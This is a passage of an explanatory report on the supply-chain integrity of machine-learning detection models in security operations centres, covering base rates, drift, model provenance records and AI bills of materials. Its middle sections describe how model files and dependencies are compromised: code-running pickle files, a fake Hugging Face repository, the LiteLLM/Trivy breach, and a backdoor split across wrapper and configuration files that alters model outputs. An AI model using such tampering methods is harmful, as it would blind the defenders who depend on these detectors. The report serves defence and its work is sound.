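# Supply-chain integrity of AI models in security tools: provenance, update history and performance drift

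## Models in intrusion detection and why their failures go unseen

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs of attack. It uses both signatures, which are fixed patterns that an expert writes for each known attack, and machine learning, in which software learns from past examples which events are suspicious. A detection model is a machine-learning model whose output decides or ranks security alerts, whether it sorts network connections, scores files for malware or summarises alerts for a human reader. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks, may depend on several such models.

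Many SOCs run models they did not make. Product vendors train some of these models, research groups post others to public repositories, and others run on the servers of companies that sell access to them. Supply-chain integrity concerns what the SOC can know about where each model came from, what has changed in it since, and whether it still catches attacks as well as it did when someone approved it.

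### From event to alert

Suppose a workstation in an accounts department opens a connection at night to a server abroad and sends it 40 megabytes. A sensor records the connection. The sensor might be Zeek, a widely used open-source network monitor, or an agent on the workstation that also notes which program opened the connection. Feature extraction then turns the record into a row of numbers: duration, bytes sent and received, destination port, and how many other machines the workstation contacted in the same hour. The model takes that row and returns a score, say 0.83. The tool raises an alert if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.85.

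An alert usually goes next to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers alerts from many tools, and then to human analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts usually divide the work: tier 1 makes a first judgement, tier 2 investigates and escalates, and tier 3 hunts for threats and does forensic work.

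A change at any point along this path can change the verdict. If a new release of the feature code measures transfers in kilobytes instead of bytes, the score of that 40-megabyte transfer may fall sharply, even though the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are unchanged. Protection therefore needs to cover the whole artefact, meaning all the files that determine the model's behaviour: weights, configuration, feature code, templates and thresholds.

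### Where the models sit and who supplies them

The accounts-department example uses a network-flow classifier, which classifies summaries of connections. Malware scanners on endpoints (laptops, servers, phones) score files and running programs, and mail filters score messages and attachments. Anomaly detectors instead learn what is normal for a machine, user or network and score departures from it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, a 2026 paper on attacks against language-model detectors, reports that signature systems are precise on known attacks but fail on new ones, while anomaly detectors can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. It also cites an older warning by the security researchers Sommer and Paxson that models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the variety of real traffic.

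Language models are mostly used after detection, to summarise, group or rank alerts that other tools have raised. Some organisations already use them this way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits language-model triage with helping to flag an intrusion into the company's own systems. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish the upstream tools that generate alerts from the downstream tools that screen them, and note that the quality of the upstream tools limits how well the downstream ones can perform. A triage model can't recover an attack that raised no alert, and it can also discard valid alerts.

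Each of these models has a supplier, and an annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives a rough idea of the mix. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, 38% use vendors' tools without customising them, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own. These figures describe tools, and one tool may contain models from several sources. A vendor's product may send alerts to a hosted model, meaning one whose files the user never holds, which the vendor rents from an API provider. The 20% who build their own tools may also depend on outside suppliers, because a home-built detector may start from downloaded weights.

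Security researchers use the word "provenance" for two unrelated things. Model provenance is the record of who made a model, from which data, code and parent models, and what anyone did to it afterwards. A provenance graph records events on a computer. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) defines it as a directed graph whose nodes are processes, files and network sockets and whose edges are interactions between them, such as a process reading a file. Each edge typically has a type and a time.

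"Provenance-based intrusion detection" runs on provenance graphs. In the usual design, a neural network trains on benign activity by learning to predict, for instance, what type of edge joins two nodes. In operation, its prediction error is the anomaly score, and a score above a threshold counts as a detection. One configuration in *PIDSMAKER* takes the threshold from the largest error on validation data, so a change in that data could change the threshold even if the network stays the same. A provenance-based detector therefore needs model provenance as much as any other detector does, and a product that advertises "provenance" may not provide it.

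### The base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of real attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. An analyst with a full queue cares more about precision, the share of alerts that are real. Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of events that are attacks.

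Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what follows. He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. With b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

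$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

Because b, the base rate of intrusions, is tiny, the false-positive rate largely determines what share of alarms are real. Even with perfect recall, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. These figures depend on the number of intrusions, which Axelsson acknowledged he had to assume.

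His argument is famous for what it implies about false alarms, but what it implies about missed attacks matters more here. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson points out that at the low false-positive rate, a fall in recall from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. He also calculates the chance that an event is harmless given that no alarm sounded, and finds it close to 1 whatever the recall. Because attacks are so rare, even a detector that has become much worse is nearly always right when it raises no alarm.

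A larger network might produce 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 95 of the attacks and about 10,000 harmless events. Recall could then fall to 70% with nothing else changed, or it could fall to 70% while a stricter threshold or a new version also halves the false-positive rate.

| Per day | 95% recall | 70% recall | 70% recall, half the false-positive rate |
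|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| All alerts | about 10,095 | about 10,070 | about 5,070 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 0.70% | 1.4% |

In the middle column, missed attacks have risen sixfold, while alerts have fallen by 0.25%. A dashboard of alert volume would not show this rise. If harmless events set off false alerts independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would typically move the daily total by about 100, four times the fall in alerts. Overall accuracy would not show the rise either, since it stays at 99.9%, and even a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.999%.

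The last column is worse because it looks like progress, with analysts having half the work and a larger share of their alerts being real. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a lower false-alarm rate may accompany either better detection or more missed attacks. It calls for both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate from the same detector, decision rule and evaluation set.

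### What a real alert queue looks like

The example is simplified, but its scale is realistic. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, collected by the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. After the SOC introduced automatic blocking, a team of nine still had about 13,764 alerts a day to handle. Daily totals varied so widely that a drop of 25 alerts would be invisible. On three days with successful attacks in the later part of the data, the SOC logged 17,839, 17,946 and 24,921 alerts, and a wave of scanning for one newly published vulnerability caused other peaks.

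A SOC that fully investigated every alert could count confirmed attacks instead, and would see the count fall from 95 to 70. It still would not know why, since a day with 74 attacks and a detector that had not degraded would also yield 70. Crowley reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most-reported SOC metric for ten years running, and objects that it measures volume, not value. The objection applies more strongly to a detection model, because a falling count may mean that there were fewer attacks or that the detector missed more of them.

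Following every alert to the end is also harder than the table implies, because real alerts do not divide cleanly into true and false. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that SOC practitioners attribute most of their false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms with a legitimate explanation, such as the organisation's own vulnerability scanner. In the later part of the data from Yang and colleagues, 49% of alerts were benign triggers, 27% came from failed attacks, 24% had no clear cause, and 0.01% came from successful attacks. With the same detector, a SOC that counts failed attacks as true positives will report far higher precision than one that doesn't. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts under such a load start to suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity. This creates further gaps in detection that no measurement of the model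 would reveal.

### Three ways to lose recall

The fall from 95% to 70% can result from tampering, in which someone alters the model's files or training data so that certain attacks pass. It can also result from a faulty or unrecorded update, even without an attacker. For example, a vendor might ship a new version overnight with a different threshold, and the SOC might have no log of which version produced which verdicts.

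The remaining cause is decay, in which the files stay the same but the environment changes. Data drift is a change in the inputs over time. For example, traffic volumes rise when staff start making video calls all day, which may or may not reduce accuracy. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. If attackers begin sending stolen files through the same cloud storage that employees use, input values that used to indicate routine work may now indicate theft, and an unchanged model will misclassify them.

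Distinguishing the causes matters because they need different repairs. Reinstalling the approved file fixes a tampered copy but not decay. Retraining on recent data may fix decay, but it makes matters worse if an attacker planted examples in that data. The causes are harder to separate in one case. Axelsson noted in 2000 that an attacker might gradually teach an anomaly detector to treat his activities as normal. That would look like drift to the SOC. In *SecMLOps*, a framework for securing machine learning in operation, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list "drift exploitation" as a threat alongside data poisoning (changing a model by inserting or altering its training examples). They also argue that ordinary software methods often handle the versioning, retraining and monitoring of models badly.

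When most software fails, somebody usually complains. Employees underpaid by a payroll program will report it by the end of the month. A detector's false alarms also get noticed, by the analyst who wastes an hour or the employee whose mail never arrives. But a missed attack produces no error message, because the detector scored it below the threshold and treated it as an ordinary event. The attacker is likely the only person who knows about the miss, and benefits from keeping it quiet and using it again. The miss rate can therefore rise above the rate measured in testing, since an attacker who finds a blind spot can send everything through it.

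In the Illinois data, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period raised no relevant network alert. Account owners or other users reported two, and other parties or tools found the other two. This is a small sample from one research centre. The alerts also came from hand-written rules, not a learned model, but how a miss comes to light doesn't depend on how the detector reaches its verdict. In one of the attacks that did raise alerts, in November 2021, an intruder entered through a database account that had no password. The first alert came only after the break-in, when the intruder used the captured server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. Yang and colleagues remark that an attacker who had stayed dormant would have been difficult to detect.

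## How a detection model can be compromised before it is installed

A SOC that wants to flag malicious scripts on employees' laptops might download a model from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, install the Python libraries the model needs and set a threshold. Someone has already collected and labelled example scripts, trained the model, saved it as a set of files and uploaded them. An attacker who compromises any of these steps can change what the SOC installs, and some changes are much easier to notice than others.

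The table follows the order of this chain. A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular string in a script. A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, which changes if any byte of the file does.

| Link | What an attacker could change | What the defender would then see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or relabel examples so that the model learns to pass certain attacks | Genuine files from the genuine maker, with normal test scores |
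| Training run | Alter the weights or the training code to plant a backdoor | The same, unless a test happens to contain the trigger |
| Repository | Replace the files, or publish a copy under a similar name | A familiar name and description |
| Packaging | Hide code in the model file, or edit a template, setting or threshold | Unexpected processes or connections if code runs; otherwise nothing unusual, and perhaps unchanged weights |
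| Dependencies | Put malware into a library that the model needs | A normal model, and perhaps stolen passwords weeks later |
| Delivery | Point a download or update at a different file | The right name and version number, but a wrong digest if anyone compares it |

Detection models are more exposed than most to tampering through their training data, because attackers write some of it. A malware classifier has to learn from malware, and a vendor may collect samples from customers or from public feeds, where anyone can submit a file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) classes both data poisoning and backdoored weights as attacks that a defender can detect offline. The model's maker is better placed to detect them than a SOC that receives the finished weights without the training data.

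Public incident reports contain little about those two links. They mostly cover repositories, packaging, dependencies and delivery, where attackers leave traces that outsiders can find.

### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how loading such a file can run an attacker's code. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions import a Python function and call it with arguments from the file. A legitimate model file uses them to reassemble the model's layers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Those commands run as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has scored any events, and with all the access of the program that loaded it. In a SOC, that program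 may be able to read logs from the whole organisation.

In February 2024 the software-security company JFrog reported about 100 such models on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one that opened a remote shell to an address on a South Korean research network, which would have given whoever was at the other end control of the machine. ("Backdoor" here means remote access to a computer, not a trigger inside a model.) Hugging Face scanned uploads and marked suspicious files as unsafe, but did not block downloads of them.

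JFrog says that its figure of 100 counts only models with real, harmful payloads, yet the same article says that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers and bug hunters testing what they could get away with. Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reproduces a news article that quotes JFrog as calling 10 of the models "truly malicious".

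More malicious models have been found since 2024. The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle files in February 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of being notified, according to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) catalogue of supply-chain attacks. In May 2026, JFrog (2026) counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. That count depends partly on how many models JFrog scanned and what it classed as malicious, so the fivefold increase since 2024 does not establish that attacks rose fivefold. Neither count measures how many people loaded the files.

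Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only the weights, so loading it reads numbers into memory without calling any functions. This removes the risk that the weights file itself runs code. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits. But it doesn't show whether the numbers are the ones the maker trained, and it has no effect on any scripts that come with the file. It also suits neural networks better than the decision-tree models common in malware and network-flow detection, which teams often save with pickle.

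Adoption of safetensors is incomplete. Kellas and colleagues looked at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, where a carelessly written script may still load it.

Most scanners of model files look for functions on a list of forbidden ones, so they miss some malicious files. An attacker can use a dangerous function that is not on the list, or reach a listed one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built one model of each kind, and both passed two leading scanners. A scanner may also fail to read a file that Python will run. In the 2025 case, damaged pickle files could still execute code, and the maintainers of PickleScan, the most widely used scanner, had to improve it to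 detect threats in such files. That December, JFrog disclosed three more flaws in PickleScan that let malicious models through, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. One of them caused the scanner to misjudge a file's type, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*. Even a perfect scanner of this kind would find only code, because it does not test what the weights do.

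The opposite approach is to load a file only if every function in it appears on an approved list. PyTorch, the most common library for building neural networks, has done this by default since November 2024, but it also blocks some harmless models. When Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickle models, 15.4% contained at least one that PyTorch would not load, and some libraries turn the protection off. Their tool analyses each library's source code to build a separate approved list for it. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

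### Familiar names

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A SOC might well use such a model to clean its logs before sending them to an outside service. Within weeks, a copy appeared on Hugging Face under the account "Open-OSS". The security company HiddenLayer identified the copy as malicious on 7 May.

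HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attackers copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a loading script. The script first displayed fake training output. Then a function labelled as an integrity check fetched commands from a public text-sharing site and ran them without opening a window. On Windows machines, this delivered malware that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the commands were on another site, the attackers could change the attack without changing the repository, and a scan of the repository's files would not have found the final malware.

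The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. The number of real victims is unknown and could be a small fraction of the downloads. HiddenLayer also found six older repositories from the same operation, under a different account, with a nearly identical script. Several borrowed the names of well-known models, and all six had been online since 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery.

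Safetensors would not have helped here, because the harmful code was in a separate script that people following the instructions would run. An engineer would have been safe following the link from OpenAI's own page, but might not have been after searching Hugging Face and trusting the ranking.

A model downloaded under the correct name may still come from someone other than its original publisher. If a publisher deletes its account and the platform lets someone else register the same name, a script that fetches "account/model" every night will download whatever the new owner uploads. Reviewing the script won't reveal the change, because its text stays the same. Some attackers register names that nobody has used yet. In the Help Net Security interview *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security vendor Zentera Systems, describes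 a campaign called Phantom Raven. Its operators register the names of software packages that AI coding assistants invent by mistake, then wait for a developer or an automated agent to install them.

### Attacks through templates and settings

The malware in these cases targeted passwords and did not alter the models' verdicts. An attacker who wants to control the verdicts may not need to change the weights. Anyone who could edit the threshold in the configuration file could suppress the alert about the accounts department's night-time transfer, and the digest of the weights file would still match.

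Language models give an attacker more files to tamper with. A template places the alert inside a longer prompt, a configuration file sets how the model generates its answer, and code called the wrapper assembles the prompt and may reformat the answer before an analyst reads it. Arif and colleagues tested whether someone could hide an attack in these files while leaving the model itself unchanged. They split the trigger between two of the files. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the configuration file contained two digests, one of the marker (computed with a secret key) and one of the wrapper. Each time the model answered a question, the wrapper recomputed both digests. If they matched the stored ones, it altered the answer, and otherwise it passed the answer on unchanged. Triggers placed entirely in one file also worked but were easy to spot on inspection.

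Across fifteen models, the mechanism switched on exactly when it was designed to. In the five models that Arif and colleagues used for their main comparison, the altered output got through in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence in place. It still got through in roughly 70% to 80% of cases with file scanners, an output filter, or signatures that covered the weights but not the wrapper and configuration. Ordinary accuracy tests would have shown little, since accuracy on a standard sentiment-classification test only fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. Arif and colleagues argue that signing the complete set of files would block the attack, because nobody could then change the wrapper unnoticed. However, this doesn't help if the attacker signs the files.

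The experiment has limits as evidence about security tools. The alterations were harmless, such as an added banner or disclaimer, and none of the tasks involved security alerts. The secret key also has to be on the machine where the model runs, which fits a dishonest contractor who sets up the system better than a stranger who uploads files. An alteration that reordered lists succeeded only 17% of the time, mainly because few answers contained a list. It may matter more in a SOC, where a triage model often produces little besides lists and an intruder may only need to move one alert from the top of a queue to the bottom.

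### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many language models through one interface, so a triage tool may depend on it without the SOC having chosen it. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index where most Python users get packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that these versions searched the machine they ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. The attacker had bypassed the project's normal release process, and the source code on GitHub was clean, so a review of that code would not have found the malicious code.

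According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the poisoned versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM is cautious in its own notice and tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

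The malware was discovered quickly partly by luck. Trend Micro reports that a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, it might have kept collecting credentials for much longer.

LiteLLM's maintainers trace the break-in to Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically during its build process. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's two leaders say that a compromised copy of Trivy read the passwords for publishing new releases, which the build system kept where every step could see them. They had not fixed the version of Trivy, so the system fetched the newest one. They call this their "present understanding", while PyPI states the Trivy connection as fact.

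In its own account, *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), Aqua Security reports that attackers first stole an access token in late February. The team behind Trivy, Aqua's vulnerability scanner, found the intrusion and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of its companion tool for automated builds, so that a label such as "version 0.34" now led to malicious code. Aqua contained this within about three hours, but the attackers got back in three days later. LiteLLM's poisoned release came five days after the 19 March attack. Together, these accounts make it very likely that the attack on LiteLLM began with the compromise of Trivy.

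Very little looked wrong to people running Trivy. In the companion tool, the malicious code ran before the genuine scan, so users still saw the results they expected. The attackers had also copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original changes. Akamai (2026) reports that the same pattern of attack appeared a few days later in KICS, a Checkmarx scanner also hit in the campaign, before it reached LiteLLM. Security scanners attract attackers because teams run them automatically, on nearly everything, and often with access to secrets.

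PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took whatever version was newest. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which pins the version of each library, were not affected. PyPI now recommends that developers wait a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have been enough in this case, but it would delay urgent fixes unless the team exempts them.

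### How common is tampering with the weights?

Lee says in the Help Net Security interview that most supply-chain incidents today hit developers' everyday tools and open-source packages, while manipulated weights remain mainly a subject of research and conference demonstrations. He speaks for a company that sells security products, and he offers no figures. But the incidents above are consistent with his claim. The attackers hid code in model files, scripts, libraries and a scanner, and none of the accounts describes an attacker changing a model's weights to make it give wrong answers.

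This evidence came to light because the LiteLLM malware crashed machines, HiddenLayer found a script it could read, and JFrog's scanners look for code. Altered weights would leave none of these traces. A malware classifier altered to pass one family of malicious files would load normally, open no unusual connections and score well on its usual tests. Lee himself warns that the discovery of a single campaign could show that the threat is more than theoretical. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

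There are also reasons to think the true number is low. Attackers can use stolen passwords at once, against anyone who installs the package, but an altered detector helps them only if they later break into an organisation that runs it. Ordinary evasion, in which attackers adjust their malware until the detector passes it, is often easier. Altering a detector makes more sense for an attacker who has a particular target or has got inside a vendor whose model protects thousands of customers.

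None of the incidents described here involved a tampered detection model inside a security product. The Trivy case comes closest, but the attackers changed the program's code, and Trivy looks up known vulnerabilities rather than scoring events with a learned model. Aqua Security says it has found no sign that its commercial products were affected. Those products run an older, separately reviewed copy of Trivy, which never received the malicious version.

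This is a reason for a SOC with limited time to deal with packages and downloads first, where attacks are frequent and pinned versions would have stopped some of them. But a compromised package could also lead to a compromised model. The LiteLLM malware collected cloud credentials, and many teams keep their training data and finished models in cloud storage. No account of the incident mentions anyone using the stolen credentials to alter a model. Still, a team that installed one of the poisoned versions on a machine with write access to its detection models should check those models as well as change its passwords.

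## Recording what a model is made of and where it came from

A team that learns it has installed a poisoned version of LiteLLM needs to find every machine that runs it, and then every detection model that someone could have altered from those machines. The team can find the machines quickly if it has a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components, for each piece of software it runs, because it can search all the SBOMs at once for the package's name and version. But a list of libraries doesn't show which weights a tool loads, who trained them or on what data. An AI bill of materials adds this information by listing the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system, with their versions and origins.

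### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026 (on 12 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). It recommends what such a bill of materials should contain, setting out 50 elements in seven clusters. Seven national agencies wrote it with the European Commission. They include Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which hosts a copy, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

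| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the bill, when, with which tool and at what stage of development; the author's signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | Name, version and producer of the whole system; its components; how data moves between them and to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Identity, origin, training and limitations of each model |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, content, digest, statistics, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
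| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, such as robustness, and operational ones, such as uptime |

Five of the thirteen fields in the models cluster identify the model: name, identifier, version, producer and timestamp. The identifier is a key, such as a package address, that software can look up in a vulnerability database. The producer field can name several companies, because one may train a model and another adapt it. Two more fields hold the model's hash value and the algorithm that computed it. The description field covers what the model can do, its known weaknesses and the models it derives from. The other five fields cover architecture and size, inputs and outputs (including how the system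 prepares the inputs), training methods, licence, and links to outside documents such as research papers.

Lineage may be the most useful of these after an incident. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, a SOC with good records can work out within minutes which of its detectors were built from it. This only works if each bill identifies the parent model exactly, preferably by digest, because a name and version can refer to different files at different times.

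The elements are all voluntary, and the agencies state that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. A producer could fill in every element and still leave out much of what a SOC needs. The hash can cover only the weights, and would then miss the kind of attack that Arif and colleagues hid in the wrapper and configuration files. No element is specifically for the alert threshold. The examples of operational measures are ones such as uptime and latency, and don't include recall, the false-positive rate or the date of measurement. The working group allows extra elements, so a SOC can add these details itself.

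### Making the bill

CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their general advice on SBOMs in July 2026. The update, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), names SPDX and CycloneDX as widely used data formats and advises organisations to accept any format that is widely used and works with other tools. People and software can read both formats, which come from open international processes.

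The two formats differ little for a detection model. CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP maintains, attaches a "model card" to each model that can include performance figures and technical limitations. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added separate profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0, including a field for the decision threshold behind a reported metric. The ISO edition of SPDX dates from 2021 and lacks these profiles, so a buyer who wants them should ask for version 3. Otherwise, it makes sense to use whichever format the SOC's vulnerability scanner already reads.

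A generator tool can list the libraries and compute the digests, but it can't identify the training data from the finished weights. The training script should therefore record each dataset's source, dates and digest in the bill of materials as it runs, and a person should add how the team labelled the data and what the model is known to miss. The metadata cluster has a field for whether the author made the bill before, during or after the build. This timing matters more for models than for most software, because someone who writes a bill for a downloaded model can only repeat the publisher's claims about the training data.

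General-purpose SBOM generators may also omit the files that determine a security tool's verdicts. CISA's advice allows an SBOM to leave out non-code files, although the SBOM may include security-relevant ones such as configuration. Weights, thresholds and prompt templates are non-code files, so a team should check that its generator covers them.

CISA recommends a new bill for every version or update and a revised one whenever the author finds an error. The author should also sign each bill. A signature shows who wrote the bill and that nobody has changed it since. The author may still have made a mistake, and the bill must be checked separately against the installed files. The team should keep its bills where the accounts that update models can't change them, so that an intruder who uses one of those accounts to replace a model can't also edit its record.

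### The eight-country guidance

The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued broader joint advice on AI supply chains, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) hosts as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The agencies ask buyers to identify their suppliers and subcontractors and to require both an SBOM and an AI bill of materials. They also ask buyers to put security requirements into contracts, and suggest audit rights and limits on training with the buyer's data. They say suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them.

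The agencies recommend that developers document how they collect data, use file formats that hold only weights, and use digests and signatures for both data and models. They add that digests and signatures only compare a file with what its source published, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication. They also recommend a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved, because a bill of materials describes a version but does not show whether anyone approved it for use.

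The agencies revised the guidance in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists new sections on assessing supply-chain integrity, revising risk management, quarantining and testing data, and testing performance. Quarantining means putting outside data on an isolated system and scanning it for malicious content and signs of poisoning before moving it to internal systems. This is especially relevant to teams that train on public malware feeds, because the samples are dangerous even before they reach a model.

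The section on performance testing calls for tests at the start and periodically afterwards, because an unexpected result can be a sign of poisoning or drift. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that comparing test results with reference data is worthless if someone has also tampered with that data. A model's record should therefore contain its test results and a digest of the test set.

The agencies write that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that research in 2025 found several affected organisations. They do not name any victims or describe any cases. Their statement is a reason to take poisoning seriously, but it gives little evidence of how often poisoning happens or whether it has reached detection models.

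### An example record for the flow classifier

Suppose the SOC that watches the accounts-department workstation made its flow classifier by adapting a small neural network from a public repository. The table shows a record the SOC could keep. The details are invented, but the recall, false-positive rate and threshold match the earlier example.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
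| Model and version | flow-classifier 3.2; the detection lead approved it on 4 May 2026 | Which version was running when the tool missed an attack? |
| Producer | The SOC's detection team; a university laboratory made the parent | Whom should the SOC ask about a flaw? |
| Parent model | netflow-base 1.4, with its digest and a download date of 12 January 2026 | If someone finds a backdoor in the parent, is this model affected? |
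| Digests | SHA-256 digests of the weights, configuration, feature code and threshold file | Are the installed files the approved ones? |
| Harmless training data | Zeek records from head office and two branches, 1 September 2025 to 28 February 2026 | How has the network changed since? |
| Attack training data | 2,100 connections from the SOC's own exercises in 2025; 6,400 from a public collection of 2024 | Are the attacks out of date? Could an outsider have planted examples? |
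| Labels | Analysts' closed cases; the team treated all other connections as harmless | Did missed attacks enter the training data as harmless? |
| Feature code | flow-features 2.7; transfer sizes in bytes | Did scores move because a unit changed? |
| Threshold | 0.80, which the team chose on 20 March 2026 for a false-positive rate near 0.1% | Did alerts fall because someone raised the threshold? |
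| Test results | 1 to 30 April 2026: flagged 380 of 400 attack connections (95%) and 2,000 of 2 million harmless ones (0.1%); digest of the test set | Has recall fallen, and from what level? |
| Recall by attack type | Scanning 198 of 200; data theft 114 of 120; remote control of infected machines 68 of 80 | Which attacks does the model now miss more often? |
| Known blind spots | Theft through the company's approved cloud storage; transfers split into connections under 1 MB; the warehouse, which has no sensor | Is a miss new or expected, and does another tool cover it? |
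| Previous version | 3.1, with its files, digests and record | What can the SOC return to? |

The test results include counts because percentages alone can mislead. A model that flags 19 of 20 attacks and one that flags 380 of 400 both have a measured recall of 95%, but the usual 95% confidence interval is about 75% to almost 100% for the first and about 92% to 97% for the second. If a similar test in the autumn gave a recall of 85%, the SOC could be fairly confident of a decline with 400 attacks but not with 20. Even the larger test may be less precise than this suggests, because connections from the same attack resemble each other and aren't fully independent trials.

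Recall is 99% for scanning but 85% for remote control, a difference the overall figure doesn't show. Scanning makes up half the test set, and a test set with more scanning would raise overall recall without any improvement in the model. The April test came after the training data ended in February. A test on connections from the training months would mostly measure how well the model handles conditions already in its training data.

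Most of these entries fit the G7 structure. Blind spots and the parent model belong in the model description, and the feature code can go in the description of how the system prepares its inputs. The SOC would have to add its own elements for the threshold and the dated results. It would also need a separate log of which version produced each verdict, because the record describes only the version itself.

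This record would help an attacker because it lists what the classifier misses and the score needed to raise an alert. The SOC should restrict access to the full version and keep a shorter one, without those details, for auditors and partners who only need to trace components.

### What EU law requires

The law places more duties on companies that sell detection products than on SOCs that build their own models. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for software and hardware on the EU market, including products from manufacturers outside the EU. It labels some kinds of product "important" and divides them into two classes, with stricter checks for class II.

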